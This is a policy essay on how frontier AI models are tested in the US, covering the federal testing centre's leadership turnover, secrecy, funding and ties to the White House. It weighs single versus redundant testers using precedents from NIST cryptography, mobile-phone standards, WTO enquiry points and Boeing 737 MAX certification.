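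The American centre has a budget of $10 million a year. Divided among ten testers, that would be $1 million each, which wouldn't pay for many specialists who could otherwise work at a frontier developer. Wei and colleagues recommend building up expertise inside government and suggest that fully funding NIST could make it less reliant on industry. Bollinger and colleagues identify steady funding from outside the industry as the most valuable structural change for independent monitoring.

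A central body can also see patterns that scattered testers would miss. Mehta gives the example of a method of defeating safeguards that works on models from two companies. If a developer says that a worrying result is normal for models of that size, the centre can also check the claim against results from other companies' models.

A single contact point can also be easier to watch, because a congressional committee or a newspaper can follow the work of one office but would struggle to follow twenty auditors. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, analysed a regulator that may side with the industry while advocacy groups act as watchdogs. A public hearing gives the watchdogs a chance to change what the regulator proposes, and the value of the arrangement depends partly on how effective they are. The centre's voluntary agreements involve no such hearing.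 The centre invites public comment on its draft guidelines, but it mostly deals with individual companies in private. One body is easier to watch only if it publishes enough about its work, including which models it tested, what access it had, and who had a chance to comment on the results.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a centralised government regulator, partly because the industry could capture it. It adds that groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, might also try to capture the regulator. These groups would gain less from capturing a body that only runs tests than from capturing one that can ban products, but a test of whether AI gives safe medical advice could still attract a lot of lobbying.

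Private testers can be captured too. Wei and colleagues' interviewees worried that AI auditors may have poor incentives and may come to share the industry's outlook, partly because they go to the same events. Auditors are easiest to influence if developers also choose and pay them.

Stigler wrote that the way to get a different commission was to change its political support and reward its members for something other than serving the industry. He thought it pointless to lecture regulators about independence. For the centre, his approach would mean a budget and staff careers that don't depend on how many developers have signed agreements or how satisfied developers are. But whoever controls the budget and careers would then have influence over the centre, and Mehta warns that a government could use a central coordinator to punish a company or help a favoured one.

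## What happens when the one contact point loses independence, staff or money?

In 2026 the White House gained a good deal of influence over the American centre. There is less solid evidence of how it used that influence, because the main reports rely on anonymous officials. The leadership turnover is better documented.

### Three heads in four months

The administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, in April after four days as head of the centre. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary on August 13 that many people attribute his removal to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, Burns's former employer. They may be right, but Khanna relied on press reports for this claim and asked the department for its own justification.

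Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned in July. A named Commerce spokesperson confirmed the resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Khanna writes in one part of his letter that Fall resigned and in another that the White House ousted him, which no official has confirmed. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then became acting director. The centre still had no permanent head on November 8 (Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026), by which time the post had been open for longer than Fall had held it.

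A vacancy in the top job probably harms a contact point more than it would harm an ordinary laboratory. The teams can keep running tests under an acting head, but a contact point also needs someone to settle terms with five developers and argue with the Treasury and the NSA about who tests what. Raman has the rank to do that, but he also has to run the rest of NIST.

The centre also has little money. Its $10 million a year is about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and about half of one percent of the $1.85 billion that Congress appropriated for NIST. Members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) cited the $1.85 billion figure in April when they asked for full funding of NIST's AI work. Split evenly among the centre's six teams, $10 million is about $1.7 million each. The comparison with Britain probably understates American spending on testing, because the $10 million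 excludes whatever the NSA spends on testing models.

### What the centre stopped publishing

Gold reported for CNN that the centre deleted the announcement of the May 2026 testing agreements from its website within days, at the request of the White House, which thought it would conflict with an executive order.

On June 9, a week after the president signed the order on frontier models, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, whose unnamed sources identified Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. The Journal connected the instruction with fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre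 would continue testing internally and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the report, and described the president's AI agenda as "a whole-of-government effort".

Five weeks later, on July 17, the centre still released its findings on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (CAISI, 2026). In the full 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out some six months earlier. In hacking, it judged the model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which is about four months older. That four-month gap is at the low end of the British estimate for GLM-5.2. CAISI and UK AISI also published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July.

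So the centre didn't stop publishing altogether in June. The pause most likely applied to only some models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so a report on it reveals no American developer's secrets, and the administration wants to know how Chinese models compare with American ones. But the White House may instead have approved the July reports one at a time or lifted the pause for a while, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right.

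The reports do seem to have become narrower. Khanna, again citing press reports, complained that the centre's latest evaluations had dropped findings on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The key findings on GLM-5.2 fit the complaint, since they cover capabilities, safeguards and security but not propaganda or censorship. The omission is odd because the administration, in its AI Action Plan, had told the centre to study this question and to publish its evaluations "as appropriate".

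By November, ABC News was carrying an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research. That claim is too broad if "research" includes guidance on methods, because the centre is still taking comments on its draft about uplift evaluations. The claim looks about right for reports on particular models, since NIST's page for the centre has been updated with the new name but still features the July assessment of GLM-5.2 as news.

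While the reports on unreleased American models stay private, nobody outside the government can compare them with the Chinese ones for signs of capture.

Members of both parties objected to the secrecy. In a June letter published by his office, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

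On August 3, two months after the order, Senator Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators still couldn't tell who was responsible for what. In a joint letter, they asked which agencies and officials evaluate models, who decides on releases, and what part the centre plays. They also asked how a company could rebut a finding and whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking.

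The June export controls on Anthropic's models had shown how much could depend on the answer. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the last controls on June 30.

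The department that houses the tester could therefore also take a product away from its customers. Nobody has shown that the centre's tests led to the suspension, but a company might well consider the suspension when deciding how much to show the centre.

### The lawsuit over the framework

The government is also keeping its testing framework secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, along with the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the scheme. It sued four federal bodies on September 1, including Commerce and Cairncross's office. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without oversight. The scheme is formally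 voluntary and this is a plaintiff's description of it, but what happened to Anthropic in June makes the description more plausible.

The government responded about two weeks later with 132 pages, with nearly all of the text blanked out. Marcus learned little from them except that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

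Protect Democracy then narrowed its request, and on October 30 the government refused that too. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement between the two sides in September. (The agreement may only have settled what officials would search for and when.) The fullest account of the refusal is on a little-known news site, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), which draws on the government's letter and its index of documents. Officials had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld them all:

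- the framework itself, seven pages long and dated July 31
- a seven-page draft of an executive order from May 24, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority
- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have a covered model before its release

The government argues that disclosure could do "grave damage to national security" and would reveal confidential business information. This is a reasonable argument for withholding the list of partners, because a thief could use it to find out who holds an unreleased model that is good at hacking. It's harder to see why outsiders can't read even one paragraph of the framework. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the question by November 6.

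For this part of the framework, companies seem to have dealt with the White House instead of the centre. The government says in the index that the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Only one of the 28 messages is described as a letter from Commerce.

Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that secrecy invites both corruption and mistakes that openness could prevent. The 2024 pilot supports her point about mistakes. Singapore's testers found their scoring bug only because three institutes compared code and logs.

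### Closer to the White House

On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed the story, which cited an unnamed White House official. The official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. An unnamed senior Commerce official said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier. If so, their role began around April, when the centre went through two directors.

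In the Associated Press's November story, two former officials, also anonymous, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two stories are consistent, but they may share sources. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Moving the officials might not fix the coordination problems. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported, from unnamed sources, that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still thought Cairncross was too slow. Cairncross's head of policy was also planning to leave. A White House spokesperson replied that Cairncross and Bessent were working closely together. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, who leads the accord's task force, his "AI czar" and overall coordinator. The three officials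 could end up answering to two White House offices and a coordinator, while the centre they help to lead still belongs to Commerce.

The AP reports that some critics worry the White House will alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued more broadly in June that agency cuts and susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in the administration's oversight. Others told the AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

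A contact point may benefit from close links to government. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts the institute's government links among its strengths, because its work feeds into regulation and reaches other agencies. UK AISI also publishes findings, which gives outsiders some chance of noticing if ministers pressure it.

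So far the American evidence fits the critics' reading better. The White House reportedly had an announcement deleted and reports paused. By November, about seven months after Lutnick's reported invitation, the centre still had no permanent director and its budget had not changed. But there is no known case of the White House changing a result. Withholding a true report is less bad than publishing a false one, but it still leaves people without a warning they needed.

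### What a second tester adds

An office that can lose its director and stop communicating in the same summer would benefit from a backup. The political scientist Martin Landau made the general case for backups in 1969, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He used a principle from engineering to defend overlap between government offices, which reformers tended to regard as waste. You can build a reliable system out of unreliable parts if there are enough of them and the failure of one doesn't bring down the others. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail at the same time one time in a hundred.

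Suppose an AI tester misses a hazard 20% of the time. Two independent testers both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, and three all miss it 0.8% of the time.

That calculation breaks down if the testers tend to miss the same hazards. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Then

chance that both miss = 0.2² + *r* × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16*r*

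With *r* = 0.5 this is 12%. With *r* = 1 it is 20%, so the second tester adds nothing. Two agencies that run the same questions on the same code might be close to *r* = 1. They could still catch each other's mistakes in running the test, but neither would find a hazard that the questions don't cover.

A shared boss can have a similar effect. Suppose a tester also can't give warnings a quarter of the time, because it has lost its staff or been told to keep quiet. Alone, it now fails to give a warning 40% of the time (25% + 75% × 20%). With a second tester whose troubles are unrelated, both fail 16% of the time (40% × 40%). But if the same order silences both, they both fail 28% of the time (25% + 75% × 4%).

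These percentages are invented, but the problem is real. The centre and the NSA are both part of the executive branch, so the White House could tell both to stop reporting, but it has no such power over UK AISI.

Some evidence suggests that UK AISI has already made a difference. Transformer points out that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. Companies choose what these documents include, and the centre may have found things that were too sensitive to print. Still, someone who relied on the centre alone would not have learned of the vulnerabilities UK AISI found.

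Extra testers also raise more false alarms. If two independent testers each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, and the government acts on any flag, it will hold up 19% of safe models. Waiting until both testers flag a model would cut false alarms to 1%, but the government would then miss a hazard whenever either tester did, or 36% of the time, which is worse than with one tester. Developers who watched Anthropic lose its customers over a narrow jailbreak will care a lot about which rule the government uses.

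### When each agency leaves the work to the other

Unlike a brake, an agency might do less because another one has the same job. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Michael Ting, 2003) models agencies that care about an outcome but find the work burdensome. Each would prefer that the other do it, so two agencies can do worse than one.

For example, suppose catching a hazard is worth 10 units to each of two agencies, whoever catches it. A test costs 4 units and catches the hazard 80% of the time. An agency on its own gains 8 units on average from a test, which is more than the test costs, so it always tests and misses the hazard 20% of the time.

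If the first agency is already testing, a test by the second raises the chance of catching the hazard only from 80% to 96%. That gain is worth 1.6, well below the cost of 4, so the second agency doesn't test and the public is no safer than before. If neither agency knows whether the other is testing, the equilibrium is for each to test 62.5% of the time. Each then has a 50% chance of catching the hazard, and both miss it 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the time, compared with 20% when a single agency always tests.

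In Ting's model, overlap helps most when the agencies don't share the aims of the politicians who direct them. It helps less, and can do harm, when at least one agency comes close to sharing those aims, because that agency would have done the work if it had been solely responsible. This is a good argument for naming one responsible office, since its staff can't assume that another office has already done the checking.

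For cyber risks, the American agencies have so far shown more rivalry than neglect. Some officials complained to the Journal that the June order assigned a new group to do work the centre was already doing. Agencies that compete for credit have a reason to run their own tests, so Ting's problem may not be serious there. It could become serious if the agencies are as unsure about who is responsible for what as the five senators were.

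The centre is the only known federal channel that tests models for chemical and biological risks before release. If it lost its chemistry and biology staff, UK AISI might still find some of those risks, provided the developer gave it access to the model.

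## What do cryptography, telecoms and trade standards show?

NIST organised technical cooperation long before it had an AI testing centre. In cryptography, it ran one process that experts still considered a model years later, and another in which it let the NSA supply a standard with a serious weakness. In the other two cases, mobile telephony and trade, nobody has put testing under a single body.

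### An open contest for AES

An encryption algorithm scrambles data so that only someone with the secret key can read it. The keys of DES, the American government's standard algorithm, were so short that by the late 1990s a determined attacker could try them all. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes how NIST found a replacement.

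In September 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to submit an encryption algorithm. Entrants had to publish how their algorithm worked and let everyone use it for free. Companies and universities from twelve countries proposed the 15 candidates that NIST announced in August 1998.

People then tried to break the candidates. The entrants were among the world's best cryptographers, and each had an obvious reason to attack the others' work. During the first conference, a group that included several entrants broke Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's candidate. In August 1999 NIST cut the list to five. The second round brought in 136 sets of public comments, and NIST published them all. The NSA simulated how the finalists would run in hardware, and its report was also public.

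NIST considered scoring each algorithm numerically but decided against it because people disagreed about how much weight to give speed or simplicity. Instead, a team of NIST staff made an overall judgement. According to NIST's slides on the choice, all five finalists seemed secure enough and had no known attacks. In October 2000 the team chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, for its combination of security, speed and flexibility. It became the standard in 2001.

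Commenters also disagreed about whether NIST should choose one winning algorithm or several. Some wanted a spare in case somebody broke the first. Others replied that products would then have to include every winner, which would raise costs and expose manufacturers to more patent claims. Most people at the last conference wanted one winner, and NIST agreed, partly because an older algorithm, Triple DES, would remain available.

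The AES competition had one contact and decision-maker, NIST, but any cryptographer could test the algorithms. NIST could reasonably settle on a single algorithm because so many people had tried to break it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the NSA

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so cryptographic software needs a good source of random-looking numbers. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate them. The NSA had contributed two of the four, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

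This generator uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points you can add together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator holds a secret number *s* and repeats three steps:

1. Multiply P by *s* and take the x-coordinate of the result as the new *s*.
2. Multiply Q by the new *s*.
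3. Output the x-coordinate of that result, with 16 of its bits removed.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. They can take one output and try all 2^16 = 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, one of which gives them the point *s*Q. They multiply this by *d*:

*d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P

The x-coordinate of *s*P is the generator's next secret number. Someone who knows *d* can use a little more output to find which of the 65,536 guesses was right, and from then on can predict every number the generator produces, including other people's keys. Nobody can do this without *d*. Cryptographers call this kind of secret access a trapdoor.

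The NSA supplied P and Q. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review published by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, says researchers had noticed the possible trapdoor by 2005. In 2006 other researchers found that the output wasn't random enough. Discarding more bits would have fixed that and also closed the trapdoor, because each extra missing bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker has to make. If the generator discarded 128 bits instead of 16, an attacker would face 2^128 possibilities, or about 3 × 10^38. The NSA told NIST that the fix wasn't necessary, and NIST accepted this.

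In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the possible trapdoor at a cryptography conference. Many cryptographers concluded that nobody should use the generator. NIST kept it for another six years. Its staff told the reviewers that they had thought a trapdoor unlikely and that the Defense Department was already using the generator. They had also concentrated on the other designs, which were closer to their expertise.

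In September 2013 news organisations claimed, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to get a trapdoor into the standard (Computerworld, *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find*). Within days NIST advised people to stop using the generator, and in 2014 it removed the generator from the draft revision of the standard.

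Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the review panel, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor. He believed that NIST's staff had acted in good faith but had trusted the NSA too much. One staff member told the panel that NIST had asked, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether the standard could have one. The second question seems to me the right test for any published method, and it doesn't require proof of bad intentions.

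The NSA's advice has often been useful. Felten credits it with strengthening both DES and an early algorithm for fingerprinting files. But the NSA also argued for cutting DES keys from 64 bits to 56, which left attackers with 1/256 as many keys to try. The agency's other main job is intercepting communications, so it can gain from a weakness that nobody else knows about.

American law required NIST to consult the NSA, but not to obey it. A 1989 agreement between the two went further by letting either agency take an issue they couldn't settle within 60 days to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and possibly to the president, and by barring NIST from acting in the meantime. Felten thought this might have worked as a veto. A 2010 version dropped the procedure, but NIST still lacked enough specialists to challenge the NSA's advice. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology told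 it to hire more, use open competitions where it could, and be ready to reject the NSA's recommendations. The June 2026 order reverses these roles for AI, since the NSA decides which models are covered and NIST advises on the process.

### Private laboratories and one validation office

A good algorithm is no use if a product implements it badly, so since 1995 NIST has run a programme that checks cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that does the encrypting inside a product. Manufacturers are not required to take part, but they do because federal agencies have to buy validated modules.

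*Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) describes how accredited private laboratories test cryptographic modules and an office run by NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security validates the results. A manufacturer hires a laboratory, which examines the documents and source code, runs the module and sends a report to the office. According to NIST's *Modules In Process*, reviewers there send back comments, and the laboratory may have to test again before the office issues a certificate.

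The manufacturer therefore deals mainly with the laboratory, which it chooses and pays. That would normally give the laboratory a reason to be lenient, but the office reads every laboratory's reports and can refuse a certificate. This review is a sensible safeguard and also makes the laboratories' standards more alike. The drawback is that every module has to pass through one small office.

Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a presentation from a testing laboratory, counted 23 laboratories and estimated that the programme had about 15 people. Testing took two to four months, and the module then spent 13 to 15 months in the queue. There were 236 modules in process in September 2025. The average wait in a steady queue is roughly

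number of modules in process ÷ number finished per month

so a wait of 14 months implies that the office was finishing about 17 modules a month. But Lawlor reports only seven validations for August and September together. At that rate, clearing 236 modules would take more than five years, which is longer than a certificate normally lasts.

The wait had been longer in May 2024, when it averaged 728 days for modules under the newest version of the standard, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. The office responded with interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five. These offered less assurance because the reviews were less rigorous, according to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) by atsec, another testing laboratory. By the end of 2024 atsec thought the queue was much better, but Lawlor wrote in 2025 that the interim certificates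 hadn't shortened the wait significantly.

By November 26, 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* was down to 181 modules. Of the 173 it described individually, only 13 were waiting for a reviewer to start, four of them since 2025. Another 69 were under review, and 51 were back with the laboratories to answer comments. The office had planned shorter reviews of some simpler modules, which may explain part of the improvement.

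Delay matters because the manufacturer has to freeze the code. If it improves the module during the wait, the version it sells is no longer the one the laboratory tested. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, one Intel module entered the list in June 2025 and waited 250 days for its review to begin. Celi and colleagues acknowledge that the office has struggled to keep up with faster software releases. They are developing tools that would check much of a laboratory's evidence automatically.

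The programme also spread the Dual_EC_DRBG problem. NIST's standard let users generate their own points, P and Q, but a module with this generator had to include the NSA's original points to get a certificate. More than 50 validated modules contained the generator, though not all necessarily used it. Laboratories could all test such a module perfectly and still approve the weakness. Their results were consistent because they were checking against the same flawed document.

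### One set of mobile specifications

In the 1990s, Europe, Japan and parts of the American market used different digital mobile networks, and a phone made for one often didn't work on another. In 1998, several regional standards bodies founded the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) to write common specifications. It now has seven partners, two from Japan and one each from Europe, the United States, China, India and South Korea.

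A company joins through one of the regional bodies and sends its engineers to 3GPP's working groups, where they propose changes and try to reach consensus. If they can't, a proposal needs 71% of the vote to pass. Once a set of specifications is complete, 3GPP freezes it as a numbered release, and after that it normally accepts only corrections. The regional bodies then publish the same text as their own standards. Companies therefore get one set of specifications, even though they still have several points of contact.

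A rival group to 3GPP wrote its own third-generation specifications, and the industry didn't really converge until the fourth generation, about a decade after 3GPP began.

3GPP also writes the test procedures, but it doesn't test or certify phones. Laboratories do the testing, mostly under two industry schemes, the Global Certification Forum and the North American PTCRB. Network operators decide whether to require a certificate, and national regulators separately control matters such as radio interference.

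The procedures are exact. A typical fourth-generation phone's maximum transmission power should be 23 dBm (a logarithmic measure of power), give or take 2 dB, which is about 126 to 316 milliwatts. The test usually allows another 0.7 dB either way for error in the laboratory's equipment. Two laboratories can measure slightly different values and still agree that the phone passes, because the engineers who wrote the test decided beforehand how much disagreement was acceptable. AI testers could set a similar tolerance for a capability threshold, but they would first need to know how much their results usually differ.

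Common specifications haven't settled every question of trust. Several governments have kept the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks, although it builds equipment to the same specifications as its competitors. A conformity test can show that equipment does what the specification requires, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a supplier has hidden something else in it or might do so in a later update.

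### The WTO's enquiry points

A country can block imports without a tariff, for instance by requiring a label or safety test that foreign manufacturers don't know about. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) tries to prevent this partly through transparency obligations. Prevost (2013), in *Transparency obligations under the TBT Agreement*, attributes renewed interest in these obligations to a growing awareness that domestic regulations can restrict trade.

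Article 10 of the agreement requires every member to have an enquiry point. NIST's office, which answers foreign questions about American product rules, is one example. Most enquiry points are in a ministry of commerce, trade or industry, according to the Belize Bureau of Standards. They can't test products or change rules, so they do little more than act as contact points.

An enquiry point is one part of a longer process. If a government plans a rule that could significantly affect trade and doesn't follow an international standard, it has to notify the other WTO members while it can still change the draft. They can send comments through the enquiry point. If that doesn't help, they can raise a "specific trade concern" in a WTO committee, and then start a formal dispute.

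Between 1995 and early 2019, WTO members sent about 34,000 notifications and raised 580 specific concerns. Only six disputes led to a report from the WTO's Appellate Body. The WTO and OECD's *Facilitating Trade Through Regulatory Cooperation* (2019) found that members send far more comments through enquiry points than they raise in the committee.

These figures fit the idea that early contact settles disagreements cheaply, and governments have changed or withdrawn some measures after discussion. But most of the 34,000 rules probably never bothered anyone, and formal disputes are expensive enough to deter countries anyway. The totals don't show how many conflicts the enquiry points prevented.

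The agreement also lets a member that can't manage with one office have several enquiry points, but it has to tell other members exactly what each one covers. If a question goes to the wrong office, the member has to make sure it promptly reaches the right one.

### How long does the tested thing stay the same?

| Case | Contact | Who tests | Who decides | How stable is the thing tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
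| AES | NIST | Any cryptographer | NIST | The algorithm doesn't change |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | NIST and a private standards committee | NIST, the NSA and outside researchers | NIST | The algorithm doesn't change |
| Cryptographic modules | The laboratory | Accredited laboratories | NIST and its Canadian partner | Frozen during review; certificates normally last five years |
| Mobile phones | Regional standards bodies, then certification schemes | Laboratories | Certification schemes, operators and regulators | Specifications freeze with each release |
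| Product rules under the WTO | National enquiry point | Not the enquiry point's job | The agency that wrote the rule | Agencies revise rules occasionally |
| American frontier AI | The centre, alongside other federal channels | Mainly the centre and the NSA | Usually the company | New models within months |

AES is the easiest of these to test consistently. The same key and the same data always produce the same output, so NIST can publish examples with the right answers. If laboratories in Canada and Germany run these examples and get different results, at least one has made a mistake. With an AI model, there is often no agreed right answer, and the same prompt can produce different replies.

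The module programme looks most like AI testing, and people have proposed accredited laboratories for AI too. But the programme would be too slow for frontier models. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by November testers were publishing scores for GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-5.6 had joined a 13-month queue when it was released, it would have received its certificate in August 2027.

Lawlor advises module manufacturers to draw the smallest usable boundary around the tested part, so that they can change the rest of the product freely. That is harder with an AI model, because further training can alter its behaviour in areas the developer never meant to touch. New tools or instructions can also change what it does, even if the model itself stays fixed. A certificate would have to specify the whole setup, and would go out of date whenever the company changed something important.

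Test methods can stay stable for longer than models. 3GPP keeps its test procedures under common control while manufacturers release new phones every year, and AI testers could likewise share rules for scoring, logging and the number of attempts. They would still have to replace the tasks as models improved or developers trained on them, because tasks can become too easy in a way that a phone's power limit does not.

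AI testing can also copy only part of the AES contest's openness. A good encryption algorithm is safe to publish because its security depends on the key. Publishing a test for biological weapons knowledge could reveal dangerous information, and publishing any test lets developers train on the questions. A tester could still publish how it scores answers and estimates its errors while keeping the questions secret. Outsiders would then have a chance to notice a problem like the unexplained P and Q.

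The WTO's rule on misdirected questions would be the easiest to copy, because it doesn't depend on what is being tested or how fast the technology changes. The White House could publish a list of which office handles each kind of AI test, and tell each office to forward questions that belong to another. Companies would then have a place to start even with several federal channels, and no agency would have to give up its own tests.

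## What do aircraft, medical devices and cars show?

Companies need approval before they can sell an airliner, a pacemaker or, in Europe, a car, whereas they can sell encryption software without asking NIST. Governments have organised these approvals in different ways. One national authority approves American airliners, though the manufacturers' own employees do most of the checks. A single audit of a medical device maker can serve regulators in five countries. A European carmaker can choose which country's authority approves a new model.

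### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new American airliner design, but it doesn't have enough engineers to check every detail. It has delegated some of the work to industry for more than 50 years. Under the current system, Organization Designation Authorization, a manufacturer has a unit of its own employees who act on the FAA's behalf. Boeing pays the people in its unit, and they decide whether Boeing's designs meet many of the FAA's requirements.

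First, Boeing's engineers test and analyse a system to show that it complies with the rules. Someone in the unit then checks whether it complies. The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the riskier parts, and certifies the design. The manufacturer is meant to handle routine matters while the FAA's engineers look at anything new or critical to safety.

Delegating certification work to manufacturers has a better record than one might expect. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. Yet American airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

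Then two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that many pilots didn't know existed. It repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The plane had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wings met the air, but MCAS relied on only one at a time.

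In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, or 32%. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The plane's MCAS flight-control software was new and critical to safety, and the FAA was supposed to examine that sort of system itself.

### What the inquiries found

Some people in Boeing's unit had seen the danger. In 2016, one of them raised concerns inside the company about a faulty sensor and repeated MCAS activation, but didn't pass them on to the FAA, and no rule required it. In a Boeing simulator test, one of the company's pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. The response time assumed in federal guidance was four seconds or less. Boeing wasn't required to share the test result either.

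The House committee's staff also found an email about a 2013 meeting, in which a member of the unit agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older function. That description would help Boeing avoid extra certification work and pilot training. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the unit's members reported "undue pressure".

The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, called the result "regulatory capture". They had some evidence beyond the delegation itself, since FAA managers had overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection.

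The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) supports a less sinister explanation, at least for MCAS. The panel, made up of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had to both approve designs and supervise Boeing's unit, and a staff shortage may have left too few specialists on the project. Some engineers there had little experience with important parts of the plane.

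A shortage of experts and regulatory capture are, strictly speaking, separate problems, but here they probably reinforced each other, because an office without enough specialists has to trust the company's specialists. The panel noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and concluded that even extensive delegation doesn't compromise safety by itself if the authority stays closely involved.

*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing had made MCAS much more aggressive during development without consistently updating the safety documents. An AI tester that approved an early version of a model could similarly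 miss important changes made later.

### One approval that many countries trusted

Other countries could have caught the problem. Under an agreement between the United States and the European Union, each side certifies its own manufacturers' designs and the other side "validates" them. Under the text published by the FAA, each authority can accept initial design applications only from companies in its own territory, so Boeing couldn't take the MAX to a more lenient regulator in Europe.

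Validation saves a lot of repeated work, but it can become a formality. Patrick Ky, the director of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), told the European Parliament in January 2021 that the agency had been getting less involved in planes that the FAA had approved. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that when the agency first validated the plane, nobody had adequately pointed out that MCAS was new or critical. The FAA could hardly have warned EASA, because it didn't understand the system itself. Several independent authorities had approved the MAX, but their approvals depended on much the same information from Boeing.

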